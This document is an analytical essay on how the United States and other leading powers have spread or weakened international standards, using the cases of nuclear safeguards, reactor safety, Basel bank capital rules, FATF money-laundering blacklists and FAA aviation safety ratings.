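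The United States gave Western Europe different terms. In 1958 six countries founded Euratom to develop nuclear power together, and its treaty gave Euratom's inspectors access to "all places and data" in the member states. Washington, which wanted a united Western Europe, accepted these inspections in place of its own, an arrangement critics called self-inspection.

The quarrel resumed over the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognizes five nuclear-armed states and requires all other members to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Euratom's non-nuclear members refused to give up their inspectorate. Under an agreement signed in 1973, Euratom continued to inspect, while the IAEA verified Euratom's findings, took its own measurements and drew its own conclusions. Japan demanded and won comparable treatment for its national system. Europe could bargain this way because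 its inspectors had been working for a decade, and because the treaty would have been of little value to the United States or the Soviet Union without West Germany.

In 1974 India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and decides by consensus.

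The United States went further than the other suppliers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made American consent to reprocessing a standard condition of supply and required the president to renegotiate older agreements that lacked it. Euratom refused the condition. Its members were building their own enrichment plants, and France and Britain ran reprocessing businesses. American presidents waived the requirement every year until 1996, when a new agreement took effect that gave consent in advance. Japan depended more on American fuel and had a harder time getting consent. President Carter objected in 1977 to a reprocessing plant Japan had just finished, and the two governments compromised on limited operation. A 1988 agreement then gave Japan advance consent too.

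### South Korea's French plant

South Korea had far fewer alternatives. In 1971 the United States withdrew an army division of some 20,000 soldiers, and President Park Chung-hee responded by starting secret work on a bomb. Seoul agreed with Washington in 1972 to forgo enrichment and reprocessing (Davenport, 2025, *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*), but it still arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from a French company.

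France, South Korea and the IAEA had agreed to put the reprocessing plant under safeguards. Washington still objected, because a government that already holds separated plutonium can expel the inspectors and build a bomb quickly. American officials threatened to hold up financing for a power reactor. Canada, which was selling South Korea another reactor, also applied pressure. In December 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned that the plant put the whole relationship at risk, including military protection. Seoul canceled the plant the following month.

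The United States had combined several threats, as Clayton and colleagues would predict, and no rival supplier could have replaced American troops. South Korea was still interested in the technology forty years later, when the agreement came up for renewal and it again asked for enrichment and reprocessing rights.

One success against a dependent ally does not show that sanctions usually work. Nicholas Miller studied the question more broadly in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), analyzing a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, assembling a new dataset of American sanctions episodes, and examining the South Korean and Taiwanese programs in detail. The sample allows a comparison between the years before the late 1970s, when a government could reasonably doubt that Washington would punish it, and the years after laws of 1976, 1977 and 1978 made penalties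 much more likely.

Miller found that sanctions since then had been ineffective against weapons programs already under way, but that they had deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting one. The countries that went ahead were mostly isolated and had little to lose, so the sanctions Washington imposed usually failed. Suppose twenty governments consider building a bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States and never begin, and sanctions stop one of the five that do. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of 20%, even though sixteen of the twenty governments end up without a weapon.

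It is hard to be sure that the threat explains the fifteen, because countries that trade heavily with the United States often have its military protection too, and so have less need of a bomb. Miller's case studies help separate the two explanations. South Korea and Taiwan both had that protection, yet they started weapons programs before the threat was credible and later stopped under pressure.

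### The Emirates and India

In 2008 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would forgo enrichment and reprocessing, which it did not yet have, hoping to reassure the world about its plans for nuclear power. A first draft of its agreement with Washington mentioned the promise only as an intention. The Obama administration renegotiated the text in 2009 to make the promise binding, and the United States could end supplies if the Emirates broke it. Americans came to call this the "gold standard". In return, the Emirates secured a clause that lets them ask to reopen the agreement if another state in the region gets better terms from Washington. They then bought four South Korean reactors whose design relied on American technology.

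India gained access to nuclear trade while keeping its weapons. In 2005 President Bush, who wanted India as a partner in Asia, offered to end its nuclear isolation. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules barred sales to a country that did not place all its nuclear facilities under inspection, and an exception needed every member's consent. Members including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand wanted conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested another weapon. Washington lobbied them heavily, and on September 6, 2008 the group granted the waiver without the automatic cutoff.

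The exception for India suppressed other suppliers' rules, though India accepted more inspection than before. India later adopted an Additional Protocol that critics consider weak. Within two years of the exception, China was going ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, India's rival, without asking for a waiver. American companies gained little from the exception. The Arms Control Association notes that none has sold India a reactor since 2008.

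### New terms for Saudi Arabia and South Korea

The United States made a larger exception in July 2026, when it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not require an Additional Protocol. Earlier talks had stalled for more than a decade, largely because Saudi Arabia would not accept the protocol or renounce enrichment. Congress had made the protocol a default condition in 2019, but the president can waive it by reporting that an agreement serves national security. The administration submitted such a report in November 2025.

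A bilateral safeguards agreement takes the place of an Additional Protocol. It covers only sites where Saudi Arabia and the United States cooperate, which IAEA inspectors will be able to visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the agency's powers over enrichment and other sensitive work would be "very, very similar" to those in an Additional Protocol (Murphy, 2026). That may be true at the covered sites, but the Arms Control Association objects that the text does not appear to let inspectors demand access to undeclared sites. The Additional Protocol was created because of such sites, and the Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would build a bomb "as soon as possible" if Iran did.

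Under the agreement, the two governments will also spend two years studying whether uranium enrichment makes commercial sense. If they agree to proceed, enrichment will at first be limited to 5% uranium-235, enough for ordinary reactor fuel, and the limit could rise to 20% after a further study. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, and it may build and run the plant itself to keep Saudi Arabia from acquiring the technology. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free to pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years.

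The Trump administration sent the 30-year U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement to Congress on August 24 for a 90-day review. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on December 3, predicts that the agreement will enter into force in December. Trump has said that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia recognizing Israel through the Abraham Accords, but the agreement does not include that condition.

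Supporters argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply Saudi Arabia and require fewer safeguards. Both have bid to build its reactors, so Riyadh does have other potential suppliers for those. The argument is weaker for enrichment, because neither country has supplied the kingdom with enrichment technology, and since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has asked its members to require an Additional Protocol, or a comparable regional arrangement, before such a sale. The United States had pushed for that guideline. The Emirates can now cite the clause in their own agreement to ask to reopen the gold standard.

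South Korea has had an Additional Protocol for 22 years and still has no permission to enrich uranium. Its 2015 agreement with Washington allows enrichment up to 20% only if a joint commission finds an acceptable way to do it. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) changed American policy substantially by backing "the process that will lead to" Korean enrichment and reprocessing, and by approving nuclear-powered submarines. The Korea Times' editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that the Saudi deal had shown that Washington treats its partners inconsistently.

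The submarines need a separate agreement, because the 2015 one forbids military use. Davenport (2026) reported in *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines* that Seoul's May 2026 plan called for low-enriched fuel made in South Korea. By November the government was seeking American fuel under a part of US law that covers military cooperation. On November 6 it approved a strategy for acquiring the first submarine, with deployment in the late 2030s, but Bahk (2026), in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, found no fuel deal with Washington.

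Submarine fuel also creates an inspection gap. Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a country withdraw material from normal safeguards for a permitted military use such as propulsion, after arranging terms with the IAEA. Inspectors cannot easily verify fuel inside a classified vessel. South Korea told the agency in September that it wanted to start talks on such an arrangement, and it reaffirmed its Additional Protocol, according to Financial News' *Submission of IAEA CSA Intent Letter Marks 'First Step' Toward International Approval* (2026).

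The talks with Washington have become tied to Korean investment in the United States. The 2025 fact sheet also covered $350 billion of that investment, and it committed Seoul to lift a cap of 50,000 on American cars that enter under American safety standards. None of these promises legally depends on the others. Yet Ji (2026), in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, reported that South Korea's National Security Office has acknowledged that late investments delayed the security talks, which have effectively stalled since June. Washington's control over nuclear permissions, which it once used to prevent proliferation, now also gives it leverage over Korean investment.

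### Collusion or shared interest

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the regime as a bargain among the great powers. Each great power gains when fewer countries have nuclear weapons, but each is tempted to let its own clients acquire them. They can resist this temptation by colluding, so that each restrains its clients as long as its rivals do the same. Weaker states then face pressure from all the great powers and have no patron willing to help them.

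The Cold War offers good evidence that rival great powers can cooperate to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and Western governments made South Africa abandon the preparations.

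Joseph Nye gave a kinder explanation in *NPT: The Logic of Inequality* (1985). He argued that most states accept an unequal treaty because they would be less safe if their neighbors could all build bombs. Ireland, which had no nuclear ambitions and belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact, first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958. Latin American governments agreed on a nuclear-free zone in 1967, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

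Shared interest probably explains why most countries joined. It explains South Korea less well, since South Korea wanted a bomb and stopped under threat, and it cannot explain why India received an exception that nobody would have given Pakistan. Collusion among the great powers explains both cases. It also implies that safeguards will weaken if those powers start competing for partners by offering easier terms. The American argument for the Saudi agreement rests on the fear that this competition has already begun.

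### Rules against reactor accidents

American reactor safety rules spread mostly through sales, without any equivalent of the Korean threats. A country that bought a Westinghouse reactor usually licensed it by reference to a similar American plant, which is why South Korea based much of its early regulation on American rules. The buyer's own regulator still made the decisions, and no foreign inspector could shut a plant down.

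In April 1986 a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded and spread fallout across Europe. Within five months governments had responded by agreeing on two conventions, one on warning each other of accidents and one on helping afterwards. They did not adopt a treaty on preventing accidents, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until June 1994. It requires each member to have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, to review its existing plants, and to close an unsafe plant as soon as practical if it cannot be upgraded. It leaves technical standards to national law and provides for no inspections or penalties.

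Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety rely on peer review. Every three years, each government writes a report on its own plants. The others read it and send written questions, which the government answers in a meeting with a group of its peers. The discussions are confidential, which may encourage candor but also means that the public seldom learns which country gave a poor answer. Unlike safeguards inspectors, who can measure plutonium themselves, the reviewers mainly assess what a government has chosen to report.

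The European Union exported a reactor safety standard by the same means that Washington had used for safeguards. It made Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria commit to closing old Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of membership, and it helped pay for the closures. Lithuania shut its last reactor at the end of 2009, although the plant had supplied most of the country's electricity. The EU had a strong motive because fallout from these reactors could reach its existing members, and it had leverage because the applicants badly wanted to join.

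The United States achieved less in Japan, where it only set an example. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site, including its power supply. They described these measures to their Japanese counterparts, who did not pass them on to the plants' operators. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's investigation concluded in 2012 that the American measures might have prevented the accident. The American order was a security standard against terrorism, and Washington had no particular reason to insist that an ally copy it.

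The responses to Fukushima were again mostly national. Japan replaced its regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and Germany decided to close all its reactors. The IAEA's action plan of September 2011 encouraged more peer reviews but kept them voluntary.

Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new reactors be designed to prevent long-term contamination off site, and that operators improve old ones toward the same goal. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. American officials said that ratification would take years and leave members with different obligations. The amendment could also have meant expensive work on America's large fleet of old reactors, so Oatley and Nabors would have expected the opposition. In February 2015 the members settled for a declaration with similar goals but no legal force.

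In 2014, before that outcome, the EU wrote a comparable objective into binding law for its members and added regular joint reviews of particular safety problems. It could do so because its governments already had a common legal system and competent regulators of their own. At the IAEA in September 2026, it was still urging other countries to keep their regulators independent and properly funded, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026).

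The United States pressed India in the other direction. In 2010, with the Bhopal chemical disaster in mind, India passed a law that let the operator of a nuclear plant recover damages from a supplier whose defective equipment caused an accident. American reactor makers would not sell on those terms, and the US government spent years asking India to change them. In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the law with one that dropped the provision on defective equipment. India also wanted private investment in nuclear power, so American pressure was probably only part of the reason.

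## Bank capital rules and money-laundering rules

The United States pressed other governments much harder about their banks than about their reactors, and competition explains much of the difference. A careless reactor operator abroad takes no business from an American one, but a foreign bank that holds less capital to absorb losses can lend more cheaply than an American bank that holds more. In the 1980s the United States and Britain got other countries to adopt a common minimum for bank capital. Since 2023 the United States has been weakening its plans for the latest version, so banking offers evidence of how partners respond both when the leader promotes a standard and when it backs away from one.

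### How a capital requirement works

A bank's capital is mostly money that shareholders have paid in or left in the bank as profit. The bank does not have to repay it, so capital absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The minimum depends on how risky regulators consider each type of loan:

required capital = loan × risk weight × minimum ratio

At a minimum ratio of 8%, a bank must hold $8 million of capital against a $100 million company loan weighted at 100%, and $4 million against a mortgage of the same size weighted at 50%. If the company repays only $95 million, the shareholders lose $5 million and the depositors lose nothing. If it repays only $90 million, the loss is larger than the capital behind that loan, and the bank has to draw on the capital behind its other loans.

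This kind of safety costs money. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 15% a year and depositors accept 5%. A bank that funds 8% of a loan with capital pays an average of 5.8% for its money, while a bank that funds 3% with capital pays 5.3%. On a $100 million loan, the second bank can charge $500,000 a year less. The real gap is smaller, because shareholders in the weaker bank should demand a higher return for the extra risk. In standard theory, the gap disappears. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues in *The Next Steps on Capital* (2024) that it persists in practice, partly because of deposit insurance and other government support.

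### From a bilateral pact to the Basel Accord

In August 1982 Mexico told its creditors it could not keep up its payments. The largest American banks had lent Latin American borrowers more than their entire capital. The next year Congress agreed to put more money into the International Monetary Fund, which many voters saw as a rescue for the banks. In return, it passed a law requiring stronger bank supervision. According to Saylor Academy's *Bank Regulatory Capital Requirements*, the law was partly meant to make regulators seek higher capital requirements through agreements with other countries, because Congress feared that differences between countries' rules would hurt American banks.

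In 1984 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Paul Volcker, took the problem to the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the main financial countries meet. The committee made little progress because its members could not agree on what counted as capital. German regulators accepted little beyond shareholders' equity and reserves, while Japan's finance ministry let banks count part of the unrealized gains on their large holdings of other companies' shares.

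The United States and Britain then agreed on a proposal between themselves in three months of talks and published it on January 8, 1987. It would sort loans and other assets into five classes, with risk weights of 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100%. This was a bigger change for the United States than for Britain, which had used risk weights for years. American regulators had compared capital with total assets, so a Treasury bond needed as much capital as a risky loan. The Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) gave the main objective as convergence "among countries with major banking centres", a group that included Japan.

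Japan had good reason to think this was aimed at its banks. By the late 1980s they had more than a third of the international lending market, with less capital than their American rivals, and they were expanding quickly in the United States, where they needed regulators' permission to buy banks. If Washington had acted alone, they could have moved business to London, but once London had the same rule, they had no comparable place to go. In the model set out earlier, the pact lowered the value of the alternative, B. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, conclude that other governments agreed only after the United States had used its financial market power to remove the option of leaving things as they were.

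By September 1987 Japan had reached an understanding with the two countries. The Basel Committee published a draft in December and the final accord in July 1988. Banks had to reach 8% capital by the end of 1992, at least half of it in the strongest forms. Japan won a significant concession that let banks count 45% of their unrealized gains on shares toward the weaker half.

The pact also influenced supervisors who faced no threat. In the annual report for 1986, the Hong Kong Commissioner of Banking listed it among the factors that would affect supervision in the territory, then under British rule. The accord itself was only a recommendation, but more than a hundred countries eventually adopted some version of it.

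### Why the United States wanted a common rule

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein gives the most favorable account in *Supervising International Banks* (1991) and *Between Power and Purpose* (1992). The debt crisis had convinced central bankers that international banks were short of capital and that one bank's failure could spread across borders. The two leading financial centers then used their power to turn that shared view into a rule. Kapstein sees the pressure on Japan as serving a purpose that other central bankers largely accepted.

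The details of the accord fit this account only partly. The 8% figure was not based on an estimate of banks' likely losses. Loans to strong and weak companies carried the same 100% weight, while loans to governments in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members were mostly rich countries, carried a weight of zero. The concession on shares weakened the Japanese requirement by letting banks count capital that depended on share prices. Japanese share prices fell by more than half between the end of 1989 and 1992, wiping out much of that capital.

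Oatley and Nabors explain why Washington would not simply raise its own requirement. They treat the accord as a way to shift the cost of American regulation onto foreign banks. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) gives this view some support, since it presents the pact as a response to "growing demands from banks with international activities" for convergence, and banks seldom ask for more regulation unless they expect it to restrain their competitors.

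But the accord probably did not hurt Japanese banks financially. John Wagster's *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) tested this using bank share prices in seven countries around 19 events leading up to the accord. If investors had expected the rule to damage Japanese banks, those banks' shares should have done badly around these events. Instead, Japanese shareholders were the only ones to make a significant gain, about 32% in total. Investors may have noticed that the 45% concession made compliance cheap while the market was rising. The result does not show what American officials wanted, but it suggests they got less of it than the theory implies.

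David Singer's *Regulating Capital* (2007) argues that legislators punish regulators both when banks fail and when strict rules drive business abroad. Regulators can normally trade a little safety for a little competitiveness. American regulators could not do this in the 1980s, because more than a hundred banks a year were failing by 1985 while Japanese banks were taking market share. An international rule let them tighten standards without giving foreign banks a further advantage.

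Singer's best evidence is the failed attempt by securities regulators to agree on capital rules in the years after the 1987 stock market crash. The talks collapsed in 1992 when the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which was under no great pressure at home to reach a deal, refused to accept a standard looser than its own. American markets were similarly dominant in banking and securities, so American power alone cannot explain why only the banking talks produced a common rule.

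Singer therefore seems to explain better why Washington asked, although Japan's agreement is hard to explain without the pact between New York and London. Concern about financial stability at home was real throughout, but on this evidence it would not have been enough unless the American government was also worried about losing business.

### The American retreat

The Basel Committee revised its rules several times. After the financial crisis of 2008 it began a third set, Basel III, whose last part limits how far large banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own models of risk. According to Mondaq's *US banking agencies support conclusion of reforms to international capital standards*, American regulators endorsed that part in December 2017, when the committee planned to start it in January 2022. The committee later delayed the start by a year because of the pandemic.

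The United States did not propose its version, which bankers call the "Basel III endgame", until July 27, 2023, after three sizable American banks had failed that spring. The Federal Reserve (2023) estimated that the proposal would raise the affected banking groups' requirements for common equity tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses most reliably, by 16%. For the very largest banks the increase was 19%, according to PwC's *Basel III endgame* (2024). The draft was stricter than the Basel standard on mortgages and on loans to individuals. The transition was to run from July 2025 to July 2028.

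Barr announced a much weaker plan in September 2024 after intense opposition from Wall Street (Schroeder, *Fed's Barr unveils sweeping bank capital plan changes after pushback, delays*). The increase for the largest banks fell to 9%, and banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion were exempt from most of the new rules. The plan never went out for public comment because Donald Trump won the election in November and appointed regulators who wanted looser rules.

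Some of the regulators had opposed the rule from the start. regreport.info's *Banking agencies propose stricter capital requirements, seek comments by Nov. 30* (2023) lists Michelle Bowman as one of two Federal Reserve governors who voted against the first draft, and Travis Hill as one of two dissenters at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. By 2026 Bowman had Barr's old job and Hill chaired the corporation.

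Their version, which the Federal Reserve Board considered on March 19, 2026, lowers requirements. The table shows how each plan would affect a large bank that now needs capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets.

| Plan | Change for the largest banks | A 10% requirement becomes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | +19% | 11.9% |
| September 2024 | +9% | 10.9% |
| March 2026 | −4.8% | 9.5% |

The 2026 figure includes related changes to the annual stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. Without those changes the cut is 2.4%. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), staff estimated that all the recent changes together, including an earlier one to a separate leverage rule, would reduce required capital across the banking system by about $117 billion, a little under 6% of the capital banks hold. Staff said the change could make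 bank failures more likely "by an immaterial amount".

Barr, who had stayed on the board as a governor, dissented. He counted more than twenty places where the plan was materially weaker than the Basel standard. For example, the committee uses a standard formula for trading risk to set a floor under the results of a bank's own models. The American plan drops the floor and uses the formula as a ceiling. Barr predicted that other countries would copy this, and that the plan as a whole "could trigger a race to the bottom on standards".

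Earlier in the meeting, Federal Reserve staff had told Bowman that the American requirements would still be higher overall than the Basel standard. Bowman had also pointed out that the plan is stricter than the rules abroad because it bars banks from using their own models for credit risk, the risk that borrowers will not repay. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six of the largest American banks also face higher surcharges at home than the Basel method would give them, although the coming reforms could narrow the difference.

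Both sides may be right, because they are measuring different things. A bank supervised by US regulators could remain safer than the international minimum requires. But a foreign government under pressure from its own banks can cite the United States as a precedent for leaving out the floor, without adopting the US surcharges.

Bowman told Congress on December 1 that the rules would be final soon, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the board has scheduled its vote for December 10.

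Bowman has also raised the possibility of the United States leaving the committee, which it did so much to make powerful. She told the March meeting that she would question whether the country should take part if the committee demanded "blind adherence". The committee has never demanded that, so the threat was hypothetical. Lisa Cook, another governor, took the opposite view, that American leadership in such bodies allows American banks to compete on equal terms.

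### Which partners loosened their rules

Britain came closest to saying openly that it was waiting for the United States. In September 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, delayed its version of the final Basel III rules by six months, to January 1, 2026. On January 17, 2025, three days before Trump took office, it added another year. The Bank of England said this would allow "greater clarity to emerge about plans for its implementation in the United States". It also cited "competitiveness and growth considerations", according to Global Trade Review's *UK regulator delays implementation of Basel 3.1*.

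This is one of the few cases of suppression by example in which the regulator itself gave the reason. Uncertainty about the American rules was enough to prompt the delay, though Washington had made no demand of London and had not yet published its looser plan. Britain also had its own reasons. A 2023 law had told its regulators to consider the competitiveness of British finance, and Central Banking's *Bank of England delays Basel III implementation until 2027* interprets the decision as both bowing to pressure to promote growth and following the American lead. The authority shortened the transition to keep January 1, 2030 as the date for full implementation, so for now Britain has only delayed the rule.

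The European Union put most of the package into force on January 1, 2025, but the European Commission postponed the new rules for banks' trading by a year in July 2024 and by another year in June 2025, to January 2027. Both times it cited the American delay and the need for a "level playing field" for European banks. Canada had adopted the whole package in 2023. In February 2025, its regulator announced that it would stop raising the floor on banks' own models until further notice, because it could not tell when other countries would follow.

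Other partners went ahead with the reforms. Australia had applied them since January 2023, Japan's largest banks began in 2023 and 2024, and Switzerland introduced the full package, including the trading rules, on January 1, 2025. Credit Suisse had recently collapsed, so Swiss officials needed less convincing than most that a large bank could fail.

So the American retreat led America's partners to loosen their rules, but unevenly. The EU kept the rules on ordinary lending, where its banks mostly compete with one another, and delayed those on trading, where they compete directly with Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. This is roughly what Simmons's framework implies for members that compete with the leader for business. It also suggests that a government trying to keep a safety rule will find it hardest to defend the parts that affect its companies' direct competition with the leader's.

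Other jurisdictions also influenced American rules. One provision in the 2023 American draft would have raised capital requirements for certain loans secured by bonds or shares. It matched the Basel standard, but Barr dropped it in 2024 because several other major jurisdictions had not adopted it and he wanted to seek wider agreement first. If the leader and its partners each wait for the others, a rule they have all endorsed can fail to take effect even though none of them rejected it.

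### Blacklists and the banks that enforce them

Unlike the capital rules, the money-laundering rules have something close to an enforcer, though the officials who list countries with weak controls leave the punishment to private banks. In 1989 the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force in Paris. Its forty recommendations include making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. Nearly all countries have promised to follow them, either as members or through regional bodies.

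A country can end up on one of the task force's lists in the following way.

1. A team of officials from other countries examines its laws, visits, and rates it on each recommendation. Since 2013 teams have also rated how well the system works in practice.
2. A country with poor ratings has about a year to improve before the task force decides whether to list it.
3. If it has not done enough, it goes on the "grey list" and agrees to a plan of reforms. The worst cases go on a blacklist, which Myanmar joined in 2022 alongside Iran and North Korea.
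4. Foreign banks then check customers from the listed country more closely, or drop them.

The last step causes most of the harm. Suppose a New York bank earns $200,000 a year from holding an account for a bank in a listed country, and the additional checks cost $150,000. The remaining $50,000 is small compared with the fine if something goes wrong. HSBC paid the US government $1.9 billion in 2012, largely because drug cartels had moved money through its Mexican business. A cautious bank will close the account, leaving the bank in the listed country without a way to send dollars. American power matters here because most international payments in dollars pass through banks that Washington can punish.

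In June 2000 the task force named 15 countries and territories in its first list, including Russia, Israel, the Philippines and Nauru. It added eight more the following year. By October 2006 it had removed all 23 from the list, after they passed laws that it considered adequate.

Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) studies the current system. Because listed countries differ from others to begin with, Morse made use of the way the task force chose them after 2010, when failing grades on ten or more of sixteen important recommendations triggered a review. She then used survival analysis, which compares how long different groups take to reach an event, to study how soon countries adopted a law against terrorist financing that met the task force's standard. Listed countries did so significantly sooner than comparable unlisted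 ones, and the effect was larger in countries that depended more on international markets. This is what one would expect if banks and investors were doing the enforcing, since a government that was simply embarrassed would have the same reason to act whether or not foreign banks mattered to it.

Studies disagree about how much listing reduces a country's money flows. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) found that the number of payments into grey-listed countries fell by up to 10%, while payments out of them did not change. An International Monetary Fund paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated a far larger effect, with capital inflows falling by an average of 7.6% of national income. Robert Kudrle (2009) studied tax havens on the earlier lists and found no consistent effect on banking investment. Listed countries are often already in political or economic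 trouble, which may account for part of the largest estimate. Governments still act as though listing is expensive.

The task force decides by consensus, so members can block the listing of an ally. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but Ukraine's requests in 2023 and 2024 to blacklist Russia failed because Russia still had allies among the members.

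### Laws that nobody applies

Morse measures whether a country passed a law, which is easier than applying it. Andrew Walter's *Governing Finance* (2008) examined what Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand did after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when the International Monetary Fund and Western governments pressed them to adopt international standards for banks, accounting and company management. All four rewrote their rules, and South Korea went furthest in applying them to its banks. In Indonesia and Thailand, regulators often let weak banks understate their bad loans, which made the banks' capital ratios look better than they were.

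Walter found that mock compliance was most likely when a rule was expensive for local companies and outsiders could not easily see whether anyone was following it. The same governments complied properly with a standard for publishing economic statistics, because anyone could check whether the figures had been published. It is much harder to check a bank's true losses or how carefully a company has tested an AI model. A government that required such tests only to please an ally could therefore accept a superficial report without the ally noticing.

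Criminals use shell companies, which exist only on paper, to hide who owns their money. The task force therefore requires that the authorities be able to find out who really owns a company. To test the rules, Jason Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company without checking his identity, in research published in 2010. Seventeen agreed, including thirteen in rich countries such as the United States and Britain and only four in the tax havens that had received most of the blame.

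Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman then repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted to form a company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 firms in 182 countries, randomly varying the wording to measure its effect on the replies. In almost half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper proof of identity, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Reminding a firm of the international rules made it no more likely to obey them. Firms in tax havens were again much stricter than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the least strict.

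The result complicates the idea that weak states only pretend to comply. The task force had listed small havens, which had suffered for it and seem to have changed what firms actually did. The United States had not adopted the rule even on paper, so it was not a case of mock compliance. Most American states let people form a company without naming its owner. The task force gave the United States its lowest grade on this point in 2016 but never put it on a list. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from it.

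## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The United States also rates foreign aviation regulators, and unlike the Financial Action Task Force, it can downgrade one without any other country's agreement. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then sent teams to 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States. It made these assessments permanent in August 1992, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016).

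The inspectors usually spend a week with a country's regulator and do not rate its airlines. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists eight things they check, including the country's aviation law, the training of its inspectors and whether it resolves the problems it finds. A country that fails any of these checks falls into Category 2. Its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights as their own. The FAA uses the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, so it holds countries to rules they have already accepted.

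A downgrade is a moderate but expensive penalty. The FAA lowered Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023, after sending experts to help fix the problems. Argus reported in *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) that Mexican airlines' share of the US-Mexico market fell from 32% to around 27%.

The FAA says that two-thirds of the regulators it first assessed had deficiencies, and that by 2022, 90% of rated countries met the standard. The comparison overstates the program's success, because in 2013 the FAA began removing countries whose airlines no longer served the United States. Still, this is a clear case of a leading state exporting a safety standard. Simmons would expect it, since careless oversight abroad can kill Americans and foreign airlines want access to the American market.

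### How one authority accepts another's approval

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft model, the aviation authority of the country where it was designed must issue a type certificate, which certifies that the design is safe. The manufacturer and the authority agree on which rules apply, and the manufacturer then shows that the design meets each one through calculations or ground and flight tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's designs, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies Airbus's, and Transport Canada certifies Bombardier's.

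Other countries then "validate" the certificate. They usually accept the first authority's decision, but they can refuse or ask for more data, as Lampert and Shepardson (2026) explain in *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat*. Repeating every test would take years, so governments have signed agreements that limit how much the second authority rechecks.

The agreement between the United States and the EU took effect on May 1, 2011. EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* describes three ways Europe accepts FAA approvals. Some are valid in Europe automatically. For others, EASA issues its own certificate without a technical review, and has 20 working days to do so according to the FAA's *Country Specific Steps to Obtain EASA Type Certificate*. The remaining cases need a work plan, in which EASA chooses what to examine based on risk and relies on the FAA for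 the rest.

A new type always gets a technical review, according to the training company Sassofia (2026). It proceeds roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer applies through its home authority. EASA does not accept an application directly from Boeing.
2. EASA's engineers meet the manufacturer and the home authority to learn about the design and identify unusual features, such as folding wingtips.
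3. EASA decides which European rules apply.
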